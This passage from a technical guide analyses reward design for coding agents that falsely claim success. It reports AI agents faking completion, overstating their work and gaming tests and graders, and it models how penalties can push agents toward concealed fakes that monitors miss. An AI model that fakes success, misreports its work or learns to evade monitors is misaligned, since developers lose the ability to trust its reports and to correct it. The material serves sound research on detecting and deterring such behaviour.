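The next step is to check that the agent sometimes admits failure, because training can only reinforce what the agent already does. On a set of difficult math problems, Granite said "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training, so only about one in 400 groups of eight answers would contain a refusal. When Jha and colleagues trained it with a reward of −0.25 for declining, it never declined. They got refusals by first training it on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by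 "I don't know". With a reward of −0.5, it then declined 39% of the math problems, but it got only 35% right, compared with 66% without that preparation.

They suggest replacing 10–20% of the answers instead. For an agent developer, real failed attempts with accurate reports are a better source of examples. The coding team doesn't need added examples, because its agent already reports 45 of the 100 failures in the audit.

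The penalty should start low and rise. At a penalty of 1, with the other scores unchanged, faking success earns about −0.15 on average and admitting failure earns 0.15, so the agent already does better by admitting failure. But it still gains by claiming success whenever it is more than about 24% sure it succeeded, so it keeps attempting hard jobs and getting practice. Nobody relies on its claims at this stage. Once its success rate on a separate set of tasks stops improving, the team can raise the penalty to 5.3 in two or three steps, checking the results after each.

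This schedule is partly based on KARL and the work of Liu and colleagues, but it always keeps the reward for an honest failure report different from the reward for a detected false claim of success. Both tested small models on question answering, so their results don't establish the right timing for a coding agent. KARL switched halfway through training. Switching a quarter of the way through gave lower accuracy, and switching three quarters of the way through left more wrong answers.

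The team then has to choose the mix of tasks. If the agent succeeds at almost every task, it has few failures to admit. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama on questions it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it then declined only 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong. Training on questions it got right about 10% of the time worked almost as well as the standard mix.

Too many impossible tasks can be just as harmful. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, an agent that had not first learned from examples declined to answer 6% of test questions when 10% of its training questions were unanswerable, and 52% when 30% were. An agent that had learned from examples declined less than 2% in both cases. Making about 10% of training tasks impossible is a reasonable start, and the share should rise only if the agent rarely admits failure. Cheng and colleagues' tool-removal method can supply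 these tasks. It produced 1,036 impossible tasks from 2,327 ordinary ones.

During training, the team should track a fixed set of jobs that the agent could do at the start. If the agent begins to report failure on these, the penalty has risen too fast or *h* is too high. The team should also watch for a growing share of groups in which every attempt reports failure. The agent learns nothing from those groups, and it can't recover once their share reaches 100%. The team should save copies of the model often enough to return to one from before the decline, and should also go back if honest failure reports disappear from the hard tasks.

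Liu and colleagues checked their trained agents' refusals by giving the declined questions to agents trained only to answer correctly, with five tries each. Those agents failed on about three quarters of the questions, so a similar agent could have answered roughly a quarter of them. The coding team can do the same by having an earlier copy of its agent try the tasks reported as failures.

The hardest change to notice is a drift toward vague reports. Gao and colleagues used a language model as a judge to sort answers into right, wrong and declined, and found that the model in training learned to write ambiguous answers. The judge could count such an answer as right if it contained the correct fact and as a refusal if it didn't, so the model avoided the penalty either way. They solved this by first searching for phrases such as "I don't know" and sending only the remaining answers to the judge.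 A coding agent could avoid the penalty in the same way by writing that its fix "should work, though some checks may need another look". If the share of such reports rises, the team should have the grader treat them as success claims.

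## When a larger penalty favours hidden faking

The coding team set its penalty of 5.3 on the assumption that the grader would catch 60% of fakes throughout training. But 60% is an average, and some fakes are harder to catch than others. Suppose the audit's 40 false claims included 25 of kinds that the grader catches 90% of the time and 15 of kinds that it catches 10% of the time. On average it would then catch 24 of the 40, which is what the audit found.

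A false claim scores 1.13 if it passes and −5.3 if the grader flags it, so easily caught fakes average −4.7. The rarely caught ones average +0.49, which is more than the 0.15 for an honest failure report. Training therefore encourages the rarely caught fakes, even though fakes as a whole average −2.7. If the agent switched entirely to those, the team would see flags fall from 24 to 4 in every 40 false claims, although the agent was faking as often as before.

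Hochberg calls cheating "concealed" if the monitor detects it less often than overt cheating, whatever the reason. "Hidden faking" has the same meaning here, so an agent can do it without intending to hide anything, just by repeating what earned a reward.

### Four actions and their payoffs

Hochberg's model, published in November 2026, describes an agent's training on tasks, some of which can't be solved legitimately. On each task, the agent can work honestly, fake success openly, fake it covertly, or report that the task can't be solved. Finished work earns 1, minus *e* for effort. An agent that works honestly on an unsolvable task gives up with a payoff of 0. Faking lowers the payoff by *k*, and hiding the fake lowers it by a further *c*.

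In the worked example, *e* is 0.05, *k* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.02. The grader catches 90% of open fakes (*d*<sub>open</sub> = 0.9) and 10% of hidden ones (*d*<sub>hidden</sub> = 0.1). The table shows the average reward for each action before the developer responds to faking and after each of two possible responses.

| Action | No response | Caught fakes lose their reward | No fake earns a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
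| Honest work, solvable task | 1 − *e* = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Honest work, unsolvable task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open faking | 1 − *k* = 0.99 | 1 − *d*<sub>open</sub> − *k* = 0.09 | −*k* = −0.01 |
| Hidden faking | 1 − *k* − *c* = 0.97 | 1 − *d*<sub>hidden</sub> − *k* − *c* = 0.87 | −*k* − *c* = −0.03 |
| Failure report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the developer responds, open faking pays most on every task, and hiding it is a waste of 0.02. Once caught fakes lose their reward, hidden faking pays more than open faking whenever

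*d*<sub>open</sub> − *d*<sub>hidden</sub> > *c*.

Hiding a fake increases the expected payoff if it lowers the chance of losing the reward by more than the payoff given up to hide it. In the example, hiding lowers that chance by 0.8 and gives up 0.02.

Withholding the reward restores honest work on tasks that the agent knows it can solve, where honest work earns 0.95 and hidden faking earns 0.87. But on tasks it knows to be unsolvable, the agent switches from open to hidden faking. Often it won't know which kind of task it has. If the task has a probability *w* of being unsolvable, honest work earns (1 − *w*)(1 − *e*) on average, which falls below 0.87 when *w* exceeds about 8%. An agent that is only 90% sure it can do a job would therefore earn more by faking it.

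The switch can take a while because hidden fakes are rare at first. Hochberg ran the example with 30% of tasks unsolvable. The training monitor flagged 29% of attempts when the penalty began and 3% at the end. A second monitor, which was not used in training and caught 60% of hidden fakes, still flagged 18% of attempts at the end.

### What a fine adds

So far a caught fake has only lost its reward, so the penalty *P* has been 0. Hochberg also considers a fine on top of that loss, which is the same as *P*. With no false flags, an open fake in the example averages 0.09 − 0.9*P* and a hidden one averages 0.87 − 0.1*P*.

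| Penalty, *P* | Open fake | Hidden fake | Advantage of hiding | Hidden faking beats honest work if the chance that the task is unsolvable exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 1 | −0.81 | 0.77 | 1.58 | 19% |
| 3.4 | −2.97 | 0.53 | 3.50 | 44% |
| 5.3 | −4.68 | 0.34 | 5.02 | 64% |
| 8.7 | −7.74 | 0 | 7.74 | 100% |

The condition for hiding becomes (1 + *P*)(*d*<sub>open</sub> − *d*<sub>hidden</sub>) > *c*, so increasing the penalty makes hidden faking more attractive compared with open faking, but less attractive compared with honesty. If the catch rates stay at 90% and 10%, a larger penalty reduces the range of tasks on which faking has a higher expected reward than honesty, though the penalty must be very large to eliminate that range.

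On unsolvable tasks, giving up beats hidden faking only when the penalty exceeds 8.7. The formula given earlier for the minimum deterrent penalty, (1 − *d* − *h*)/*d*, gives 9 when the catch rate *d* is 10% and *h* is 0, and the costs of faking and hiding lower this to 8.7.

With a false-flag rate of 5%, the required penalty doubles to 17.4. Hochberg's monitor flags honest attempts to give up as often as it flags finished work, so deterrence depends on the difference between the 10% flag rate for hidden fakes and the 5% rate for honest behavior. If the grader never flags an honest failure report, as the calculations for the coding team assume, 8.7 is still enough. In either case, false flags lower the average score for finished work, from 0.95 to 0.03 at a penalty of 17.4. If the monitor flags hidden fakes no more often than honest behavior, no penalty makes giving up the better choice.

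A penalty can also be too small to change the best action on an unsolvable task. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which presents a method for detecting cheating in AI-written code, compared two detectors as the basis for a penalty in real training runs. At one setting, a cheat that passed the tests still kept a reward of 0.56 or 0.66, depending on the detector, while a failed attempt scored about −0.08. Cheating therefore still earned the highest reward when no honest solution could pass the tests.

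### When the agent can lower the catch rate further

Hochberg's agent can hide a fake in only one way, and is caught at a fixed rate. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) lets the agent choose how much to conceal, as economists do when they study offenders who spend money to avoid arrest. Stronger auditing then deters some violations, but agents that still violate conceal more, so audits can catch a smaller share of them.

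A small change to Hochberg's example illustrates the problem. Suppose the agent could also produce a fake that the grader catches only 2% of the time, but making it lowers the agent's payoff by a total of 0.5. With no penalty, this fake has an average payoff of 0.48, compared with 0.87 for the original fake. Above a penalty of about 4.9, the harder-to-catch fake has the higher payoff. At 8.7, the original fake no longer earns anything, but the harder-to-catch one still averages 0.31, and deterring it takes a penalty of 24. A developer who had measured a 10% catch rate before raising the penalty would have no warning that the agent would switch to the harder-to-catch fake.

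Gans and Holden find that rare, random audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent can't learn in advance whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can be set higher than the reward for the task. If an agent gains more by cheating than it loses by erasing the evidence, no penalty and no audit rate will deter every type. The developer then has to improve the evidence, make concealment harder or reduce what the agent gains by cheating, for example by giving credit for stopping.

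They apply this to the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents expected to be disqualified if a check exposed them, but they could lose only the credit for the task. Stopping also earned no credit, so an unauthorized attempt was never worse than stopping. In this case, evidence of the main violation survived, which suggests that a larger penalty could have helped.

A coding team can easily meet the condition on timing by choosing which attempts to audit after the agent has submitted its report. The condition on evidence is harder to meet. The team should take test results and command logs from a system that the agent can't write to, because a larger penalty can't make up for a log that the agent can change.

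### Removing the reward for faking

In the last column of the payoff table, faking earns nothing even if nobody detects it, so the catch rate no longer matters. Open faking loses 0.01 and hidden faking loses 0.03. Hiding therefore has no advantage, and honest work earns more than either kind of faking on every solvable task.

The reward can depend on the result itself rather than on the agent's claim of success. A retailer can have the grader check the payment record for the refund, so that a well-written message gets no reward if no refund was made. A coding team can use tests that the agent has never seen and run them on a copy of the code that the agent can't edit.

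In an example OpenAI reported in 2025, an agent in training discovered two ways of cheating that worked in nearly all of its environments. After staff noticed each one and fixed the bugs that allowed it, the rate of cheating eventually fell sharply. Hochberg's model also predicts a gradual decline, because an agent that loses only 0.01 by faking has little reason to stop quickly.

Developers can repair only the flaws they know about, and they mostly learn about those from their monitors. Hochberg points out that repairs may therefore favor cheating that the monitors can't see, just as a penalty does. Repairs also do less for uncertain claims, which still need a penalty based on ρ.

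Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and changes where the model stores what it learns from cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confine the updates from detected cheats to a separate set of parameters and delete those parameters after training. This can also prevent cheating that the monitors miss, but their experiments cover only small models and simple monitors.

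### Paying for honest reports

If the developer can't remove the reward for faking, Hochberg's other alternative is to give a reward, *h*, for honestly reporting that the task can't be solved. When caught fakes lose their reward but incur no further penalty, *h* has to exceed 0.87, the payoff for hidden faking on an unsolvable task. Each point of penalty lowers this requirement by 0.1, so with a penalty of 5.3, an *h* of 0.34 would be enough.

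If *h* is just above 0.87, the developer doesn't need to check for false failure reports on jobs the agent knows it can finish, because finishing them earns more, at 0.95. If *h* is 1, the developer has to check more than 5% of reports.

Checking too many reports can encourage hidden faking. When *h* is 1, Hochberg calculates that hidden faking disappears if the developer checks about 14% of reports. The agent then works honestly when a task is less than 8% likely to be unsolvable and reports failure otherwise. If the developer checks 20%, hidden faking brings the agent the most reward on tasks that are between 8% and 35% likely to be unsolvable. The agent's report on those tasks has a good chance of being wrong, and a wrong report earns no reward if the developer checks it.

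This happens partly because a check in the model shows only whether the task had a solution. Checking the stated obstacle instead, as recommended earlier, would reduce the problem.

The model also overstates how readily agents would give up, because it leaves out the option of trying a task and then reporting failure. Even with that option, an agent facing an *h* of 0.87 and an effort cost of 0.05 would decline any job it had less than about a 38% chance of finishing, far above the coding team's 5%.

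### Paying for reports before penalizing fakes

In the basic model, the agent learns each kind of task separately, and honest reports eventually replace hidden faking even if the developer introduces *h* and the penalty together. A real model uses the same parameters for every task. Hochberg therefore repeated the exercise using one network, with eight hidden units, for both kinds of task. The reward for a report was 1, and the developer checked 20% of reports.

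In 50 of 100 runs, the network was still faking in a hidden way on unsolvable tasks after 8,000 updates. With a separate network for each kind of task, this happened in only 4 of 100. When the shared network received the report reward from the start of training, before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended with honest reports.

Hochberg suggests that what the network learns on solvable tasks also affects its behaviour on unsolvable ones. On a solvable task, a failure report earns 0.8 on average and honest work earns 0.95, so training discourages failure reports. Because the network uses the same parameters for both kinds of task, it also learns to report less on unsolvable ones. Hidden faking becomes common there, and the network soon reports failure too rarely for the reward for reporting to have much effect.

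The share of runs that stayed with hidden faking ranged from 7 of 30 at a low learning rate to 18 of 30 at a high one. With Adam, a widely used method of adjusting the size of updates, it was 50 of 50. In a smaller test with Adam, however, all three runs ended in honest reports when the report reward came first. The order in which the reward and the penalty are introduced seems to matter more than the exact percentages. The coding team's schedule already has the right order, because it gives a reward of 0.15 for an honest failure report from the start and raises the penalty later.

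Hidden fakes also spread faster when they are more common at the start. Under a penalty alone, they took over unsolvable tasks after a median of 250 updates when they made up 1% of the network's initial behavior, and after 18,450 updates when they made up 0.1%. A short training run might end before they spread, which is good for the developer but makes a short pilot a poor test of a penalty.

### Evidence that penalties work

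Hochberg chose the numbers in the example for illustration, the simulated networks are tiny, and the thresholds have not been tested in language-model training. Results from several experiments on language models are more favorable to penalties.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied AI models that had been told how to cheat and then learned to do so in real coding environments used to train Anthropic's Claude. According to Hochberg's summary, a penalty based on a classifier's verdicts prevented both the cheating and the broader misbehavior that otherwise followed, such as attempts to sabotage safety research. The cheats were blatant, so in terms of the model the catch rate was close to 100% and the agent had nothing to gain by cheating.

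*Steering RL Training* tested less accurate monitors on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The programming tasks had a flaw that let the model pass without solving the problem, and without any intervention it learned to exploit this flaw in 79% of its answers. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer, so it only canceled the reward when the model was caught cheating. With a perfect monitor, this reduced cheating to about 0%. With a monitor that was wrong 10% of the time, the model still learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%.

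Those artificial errors were random, which makes the test easier than real training in one respect. If the monitor is equally likely to miss any cheat, the model has nothing to gain by changing how it cheats. Real graders have consistent weaknesses, and the researchers saw some examples of the model learning to exploit flaws in their monitors. The model also learned less about programming when the monitors were less accurate, because they sometimes penalised honest work.

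The largest body of evidence comes from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), which Hochberg reanalyzed. The study trained models to pass a visible coding test while penalizing them according to a detector that read their internal activity. Hochberg counted the runs in which the share of solutions passing the visible test exceeded the share passing all tests by more than 30 percentage points, a gap the original study treated as a sign of deception.

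| Penalty | Runs with a gap above 30 points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 | 72% |
| 1 | 46 of 86 | 53% |
| 3 | 31 of 90 | 34% |
| 10 | 13 of 90 | 14% |

Larger penalties went with fewer deceptive runs, although the title of Hochberg's paper, *Fixed or just hidden?*, might lead a developer to fear the opposite. This result is consistent with the model, because a larger penalty also reduces the gain from hidden faking compared with honesty. The penalties in these runs depended on a detector's score and applied throughout training, so their sizes don't translate directly into values of *P*.

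The detector's scores did not reliably show which runs had improved. Of 119 penalized runs with a low score, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points. A stricter check left 67 of these runs, and 33 of them still had such a gap. All 33 used a weak version of the term that keeps the model close to its starting point. Keeping that term strong is therefore a reasonable precaution, even though El Mansouri and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy.

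### Separate roles for graders and monitors

Hochberg reports that when OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag a training sample, the company keeps the sample in training and leaves its reward unchanged, because penalizing it might select for concealed cheating. OpenAI's account of the monitoring system, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026), includes a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to evade detection.

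In August, OpenAI had announced broader graders that judge how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. If those graders lower the reward for misbehavior they detect, they impose the kind of penalty that Hochberg analyzes. The two decisions are compatible if the graders and the monitors are used for separate purposes. Graders set the reward, so training may gradually teach the agent fakes they miss. The monitors' results don't affect the reward, so training puts no direct pressure on the agent to evade the monitors, and those results remain a more trustworthy measure of how often it misbehaves.

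The drawback of this policy is that it still rewards an attempt that a monitor flags but the graders pass. For a false success claim, the agent receives a reward of 1.13 for a report that someone at the company has reason to believe is false. The coding team should put checks of plain fact, such as whether the log contains a test run, in the grader, because an agent has few ways to evade them. The team can keep a more interpretive check, such as a model that reads the whole transcript for signs of faking, out of the reward.

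### What this means for choosing *P*

A penalty based on the average catch rate can be too small for the fakes that the grader seldom catches. With *S* as the score for a passed claim, the agent gains by reporting failure instead of making a known fake only if the grader catches that kind of fake more often than

(*S* − *h*)/(*S* + *P*).

For the coding team this is 0.98/6.43, or about 15%. Its penalty of 5.3 therefore deters fakes that the grader catches 20% of the time but not those it catches 10% of the time. The next table shows the penalty needed for fakes that are harder to catch, and what finished work would then earn on average with a false-flag rate of 2% and *S* still at 1.13.

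| Catch rate for the hardest fakes | Minimum penalty | Average score for finished work |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.1 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 8.7 | 0.93 |
| 5% | 18.5 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 97 | −0.83 |

If the penalty rises from 5.3 to 8.7, finished work still earns more than an honest failure report. Above about 48, it would earn less. Raising *S* doesn't solve this, because it also raises the reward for every fake the grader misses. A fake that the grader flags less often than finished work will earn more than finished work, whatever the scores.

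These penalties deter only deliberate fakes. At a catch rate of 10%, matching the team's loss takes a penalty of about 45, as calculated earlier.

Improving detection is usually a better remedy than raising the penalty. A second grader that also catches 10% of the hidden fakes, independently of the first, would raise the catch rate to 19%, and the existing penalty would be enough. In Hochberg's example, three independent monitors that each catch 10% reduce the required fine from 8.7 to about 2.6. The gain is smaller when graders share a weakness, so the second one should look at different evidence, such as the state of the code instead of the transcript.

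The team should therefore sort the 40 false claims from its audit by kind and calculate a catch rate for each. These rates will be rough because there are so few claims, and a useful estimate for a suspect kind would take about 30 examples. If the grader caught 10 of the 30, the team could be fairly confident that the true rate was above 15%. If it caught only 2, the team should improve the grader on that kind of fake before training.

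The team should then repeat the audit each time it raises the penalty. Suppose the number of flags has halved. If the catch rate is still about 60%, the agent is making fewer false claims and the team can continue. If the catch rate has dropped to 30%, the agent is probably faking as often as before in ways the grader misses. The team should then return to an earlier copy of the model and repair the grader, because raising the penalty again would mostly target the kinds of fakes the agent has already stopped making.

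## Scoring the report separately and testing the trained agent

The coding team's reward treats each attempt as a success, an admission of failure or a false claim, but real reports often mix these. An agent might update six of the seven places that needed a change and write that it updated all seven. With a single overall score, good code can make up for a false statement about it. The main alternative is to score the work and the accuracy of the report separately.

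These scores measure different things. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed a complete review about as often when they had read less than a tenth of the material as when they had read nearly all of it.

### False claims in reports of real work

Yang and colleagues measured how often reports of real programming work contain false or unsupported claims. They used SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers on public software projects had agreed to log. They obtained 435 work reports from 500 randomly chosen sessions. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if it conflicted with the records or went beyond what they established, but the absence of a test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

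Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. The published accuracy figures for the team's automatic detector imply a lower rate per claim, with about a fifth of its 2,356 test claims unfaithful. Both figures include errors such as wrong counts and mistaken technical explanations, so neither is a rate of false success claims.

Overstated success accounted for 69% of a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, making it the most common problem. In one case, an agent ran a tool that checks code for errors, but kept only one line of the output, "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", although the line showed only that the check had run. A later check found a formatting error.

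The detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim with the records and looks for the kinds of error the researchers had catalogued. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of the faithful ones. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 4%.

If the coding team's grader matched the detector, a flagged claim would score −3.3 instead of −5.3. But the detector's catch rate was measured on agents that had never trained against it. Yang and colleagues warn that training against the detector may teach agents to evade it.

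### The same work with three different reports

Yang and colleagues propose a way to check whether an evaluation scores work separately from reporting. The check pairs one piece of work with an accurate report, an overstated one and an over-hedged one. All three versions should get the same credit for the work but different scores for reporting.

The over-hedged report is included because an agent can avoid false statements by saying very little. In one session, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but had not added it to one of the buttons. An accurate report would list the places it did update and name the button it missed. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error, but the user would no longer know what the agent had done.

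If the reporting score rewarded the number of accurate statements, an agent could raise it by padding its report. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes a model that raised its reward this way, by adding claims that were well supported but irrelevant. The score should therefore cover only the claims the principal would act on.

### Where the loss ratio returns

Suppose finished work earns 1 and unfinished work earns 0, whatever the report says. An accurate report loses nothing, a report that calls finished work a failure loses *a*, and a report that calls unfinished work finished loses *b*. If the work is finished with probability *p*, claiming success loses (1 − *p*)*b* on average and reporting failure loses *pa*. The agent gains by claiming success when

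*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*).

If the reporting score penalizes both errors equally, the claim threshold is 50%, however much weight the developer gives to reporting. The threshold is ρ/(1 + ρ) only if *b* is ρ times *a*. In the coding case, the penalty for an overstatement should therefore be 3.4 times the penalty for an understatement.

The size of the deductions also matters, because smaller ones give the agent less reason to check its work. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 3.4, the totals are 1 for a true success, 0 for any failure report and −3.4 for a false success claim, the same as in the three-way reward with *h* at 0. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.34, the threshold is still 77%. At that threshold, a check that shows for certain whether the task succeeded is worth about $850 to the team, but the agent would run it only if it cost less than about $85.

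*HACKTRACE* shows how much the size of a penalty can matter in training. It subtracts a monitor's suspicion score, multiplied by a weight, from the reward for passing the tests. Without this penalty, 82–91% of the passing solutions were cheats. Weak penalties did not suppress the cheating, but with a weight of 10 and the best monitor, 1.5% of passing solutions were cheats, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 31%.

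If the developer adds the work score and the report score before applying GRPO, an attempt that gets both right may be reinforced no more than one that gets only one right. *GDPO* (2026) gives the example of two pairs of attempts, one with totals of 0 and 1 and the other with totals of 0 and 2. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, both pairs have the same advantages. GDPO rescales each score separately before adding them.

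That would create another problem for the coding team, because rescaling the reporting score on its own can cancel the size of its deductions, as standard GRPO does with the penalty, and so remove the ratio that sets the threshold. Adding the weighted scores and dividing the sum by a constant avoids both problems.

Ghosh instead uses an all-or-nothing design, in which the reward is 1 only if both the work and the report pass. Excellent code can't compensate for a false report, and the developer doesn't have to choose a weight. But the design shares a weakness with pass-or-fail scoring: admitting failure earns nothing.

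### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that scores the report separately from the answer. After the model has answered, a system message prompts it for a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got for the main answer and gets additional reward for admitting the cheating.

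OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of misbehavior it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it failed to confess in 22% of those.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the confession reward, even though the confession grader can make mistakes. If an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing and a cheat has a 50% chance, cheating earns more reward on average. But if lying in the confession also works half the time, an honest confession earns more as long as the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time. That is likely, because a model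 that cheated can show exactly how it did so.

An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. OpenAI used a weak judge to train a model on writing tasks that required sentences of a set length. The model learned to label its sentences with the required word counts even when those counts were wrong, which often fooled the judge. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

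Most of the failed confessions came from a model that was confused or didn't know it had made a mistake. So confessions are better at exposing deliberate fakes than at correcting claims made on partial evidence, which are the claims where the exact value of ρ matters. Barak and colleagues add that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about but not to problems they didn't think to ask about.

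A confession also doesn't change the original message, so a shopper who reads that a refund is on its way is still misled if the confession goes only to the developer. The retailer's software could hold back any message that the agent contradicts in its confession. In the coding case, if confessions exposed 80% of the false claims that developers would otherwise rely on, the discovery rate, *q*, would rise from 0.7 to 0.94, and ρ would fall from 3.4 to 0.8.

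The coding team shouldn't use a confession to lower the reward for the attempt it describes. The agent would then lose 6.4 points by admitting to a fake that the grader had passed, so it would have no reason to confess. The team can instead let its ordinary grader set the penalty on the main report, and use the confessions to find the fakes that grader misses. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest account in added parameters that are switched off while the main model works, so training the account can't improve or harm how the agent does its job.

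### Tests on new tasks with new graders

The tests should use tasks and graders that played no part in training, because the agent may have learned the weaknesses of the training grader. OpenAI built some of the alignment tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) after training had finished. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. These ratios show progress between models, but a principal needs the actual rate on its own tasks to calculate its loss.

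The new grader needs testing first. Ghosh releases a task only after the grader gives 1 to every honest solution and 0 to every scripted cheat, and adds a cheat whenever someone finds another way to fool the grader. The released tasks come with 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats. The coding team can start its tests with the 16 false claims that its training grader missed in the audit.

The team should then take four measurements.

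**False claims per success claim** is the per-claim rate from the original audit. The team should also record how often the agent makes no claim. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) calculates false completion both as a share of all points at which it checks the agent and as a share of the reports the agent gives. An agent that rarely reports can do well on the first measure even if most of its reports are false.

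To measure how often the agent falsely reports failure on solvable tasks, the team needs tasks that a person or an earlier copy of the agent has finished. It can then tell the agent to attempt the ones it reported as impossible. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) forced a model that had learned to abstain often to answer instead, by blocking the words that begin an abstention. The forced answers failed on 86% of the tasks the model had declined, compared with 58% of all tasks. The model was therefore declining the harder tasks, although it could have solved about one in seven of those it declined.

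The labels "solvable" and "impossible" need checking as well. Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 correctly completed 223 of the tasks they had made impossible by removing tools, and that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B completed 678. Either those tasks were still possible or the benchmarks' graders accepted work that hadn't been done.

The team should check what the agent did as well as what it reported, a distinction that *AgentAbstain* makes in its scoring. A refund agent might issue a refund and then tell the shopper that it couldn't. The person who takes over may then issue a second refund, which costs more than a needless handoff.

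**Over-hedged reports.** The team can show reports on finished jobs to the developers who normally receive them, and count how often the developers would not treat the work as done. Agents seem to rarely understate their work before they are trained with a penalty. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build and modify other agents, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. A clear rise in understatement after training would therefore suggest that the new rewards caused it.

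**Total loss.** The team multiplies the number of each outcome by its own dollar figures. Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 coding jobs.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Finished jobs, reported as finished | 850 | 780 |
| Failure reports | 50 | 200 |
| False success claims | 100 | 20 |
| False claims per success claim | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Value of finished work, at $1,000 each | $850,000 | $780,000 |
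| Loss from failure reports, at $100 each | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss from false claims, at $3,810 each | $381,000 | $76,200 |
| Net value | $464,000 | $683,800 |

Agent A's failures and false claims cost the team $386,000, four times as much as Agent B's. Agent A finishes 70 more jobs but makes 80 more false claims, so it is the better choice only if ρ is below 70/80, or about 0.9. The coding team's range for ρ starts at 1.3, so Agent B is the better choice for them.

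Agent B may still be too cautious. If it could have finished 40 of the 200 jobs it reported as failures, those reports cost the team $44,000 in lost value. That is a reason to keep training it, but not to replace it with Agent A.

### Changing the stated stakes

A company may want to use one agent both for jobs where mistakes are minor and for jobs where they are serious, with the loss ratio ρ stated in its instructions. The team can test whether the agent responds to the ratio by running it on the same jobs with different values of ρ.

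To know what the agent should do, the team needs groups of jobs with a known chance of success. It can block the last check, so that the agent has only partial evidence, and then find out independently how often the work in each group was finished. The threshold formula predicts these choices:

| Share of work actually finished | ρ = 1 (threshold 50%) | ρ = 3.4 (77%) | ρ = 9 (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
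| 60% | Claim success | Report failure | Report failure |
| 85% | Claim success | Claim success | Report failure |
| 95% | Claim success | Claim success | Claim success |

Real agents won't switch this sharply. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fits a curve to a model's choices and defines the model's threshold as the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. The team can fit the same kind of curve using the share of work finished instead of confidence, then compare the resulting threshold with ρ/(1 + ρ) at each stated value of ρ.

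A model can look cautious without responding to the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions, with the confidence threshold stated in the prompt. Adding a line telling the model to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise in that case, but without the line, where it had more room, the higher threshold still lowered it by 5.5 points.

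Moon also checked for choices that no fixed level of confidence could explain. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% shouldn't answer it at 90%. One model did this on 40% of the questions. The coding team can look for the same pattern in its agent, running each job several times to allow for random variation.

Training can teach a model to respond correctly only to familiar wording. Moon trained one model on thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more questions than at 50%, it answered 17% instead of 31%. At 75% it answered only 1%, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93%. Larger models may do better, since some of those Moon tested responded more strongly when told the probability that an answer was right. The team should still test its agent on stakes and wordings it never saw in training.

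If training used only one value of ρ, the agent has had no chance to learn to respond to other values. The team should then check only that the agent's threshold is near 77%, and train separate agents for work with very different losses.

### From symptoms to causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent constantly gives up, even on solvable jobs | Admitting failure earns almost as much as finishing, or the grader often flags finished work | Lower *h* or the charge for effort; reduce *f*, or raise *S* to make up for it |
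| Vague reports become more common | The grader accepts a hedged claim as an admission of failure | Score hedged claims as success claims, and deduct points for over-hedging |
| The grader raises fewer flags, but losses stay the same | The agent has moved to fakes that the grader misses, or people notice fewer of the remaining false claims | Raise *d* by improving the grader; measure *q* again and recalculate ρ |
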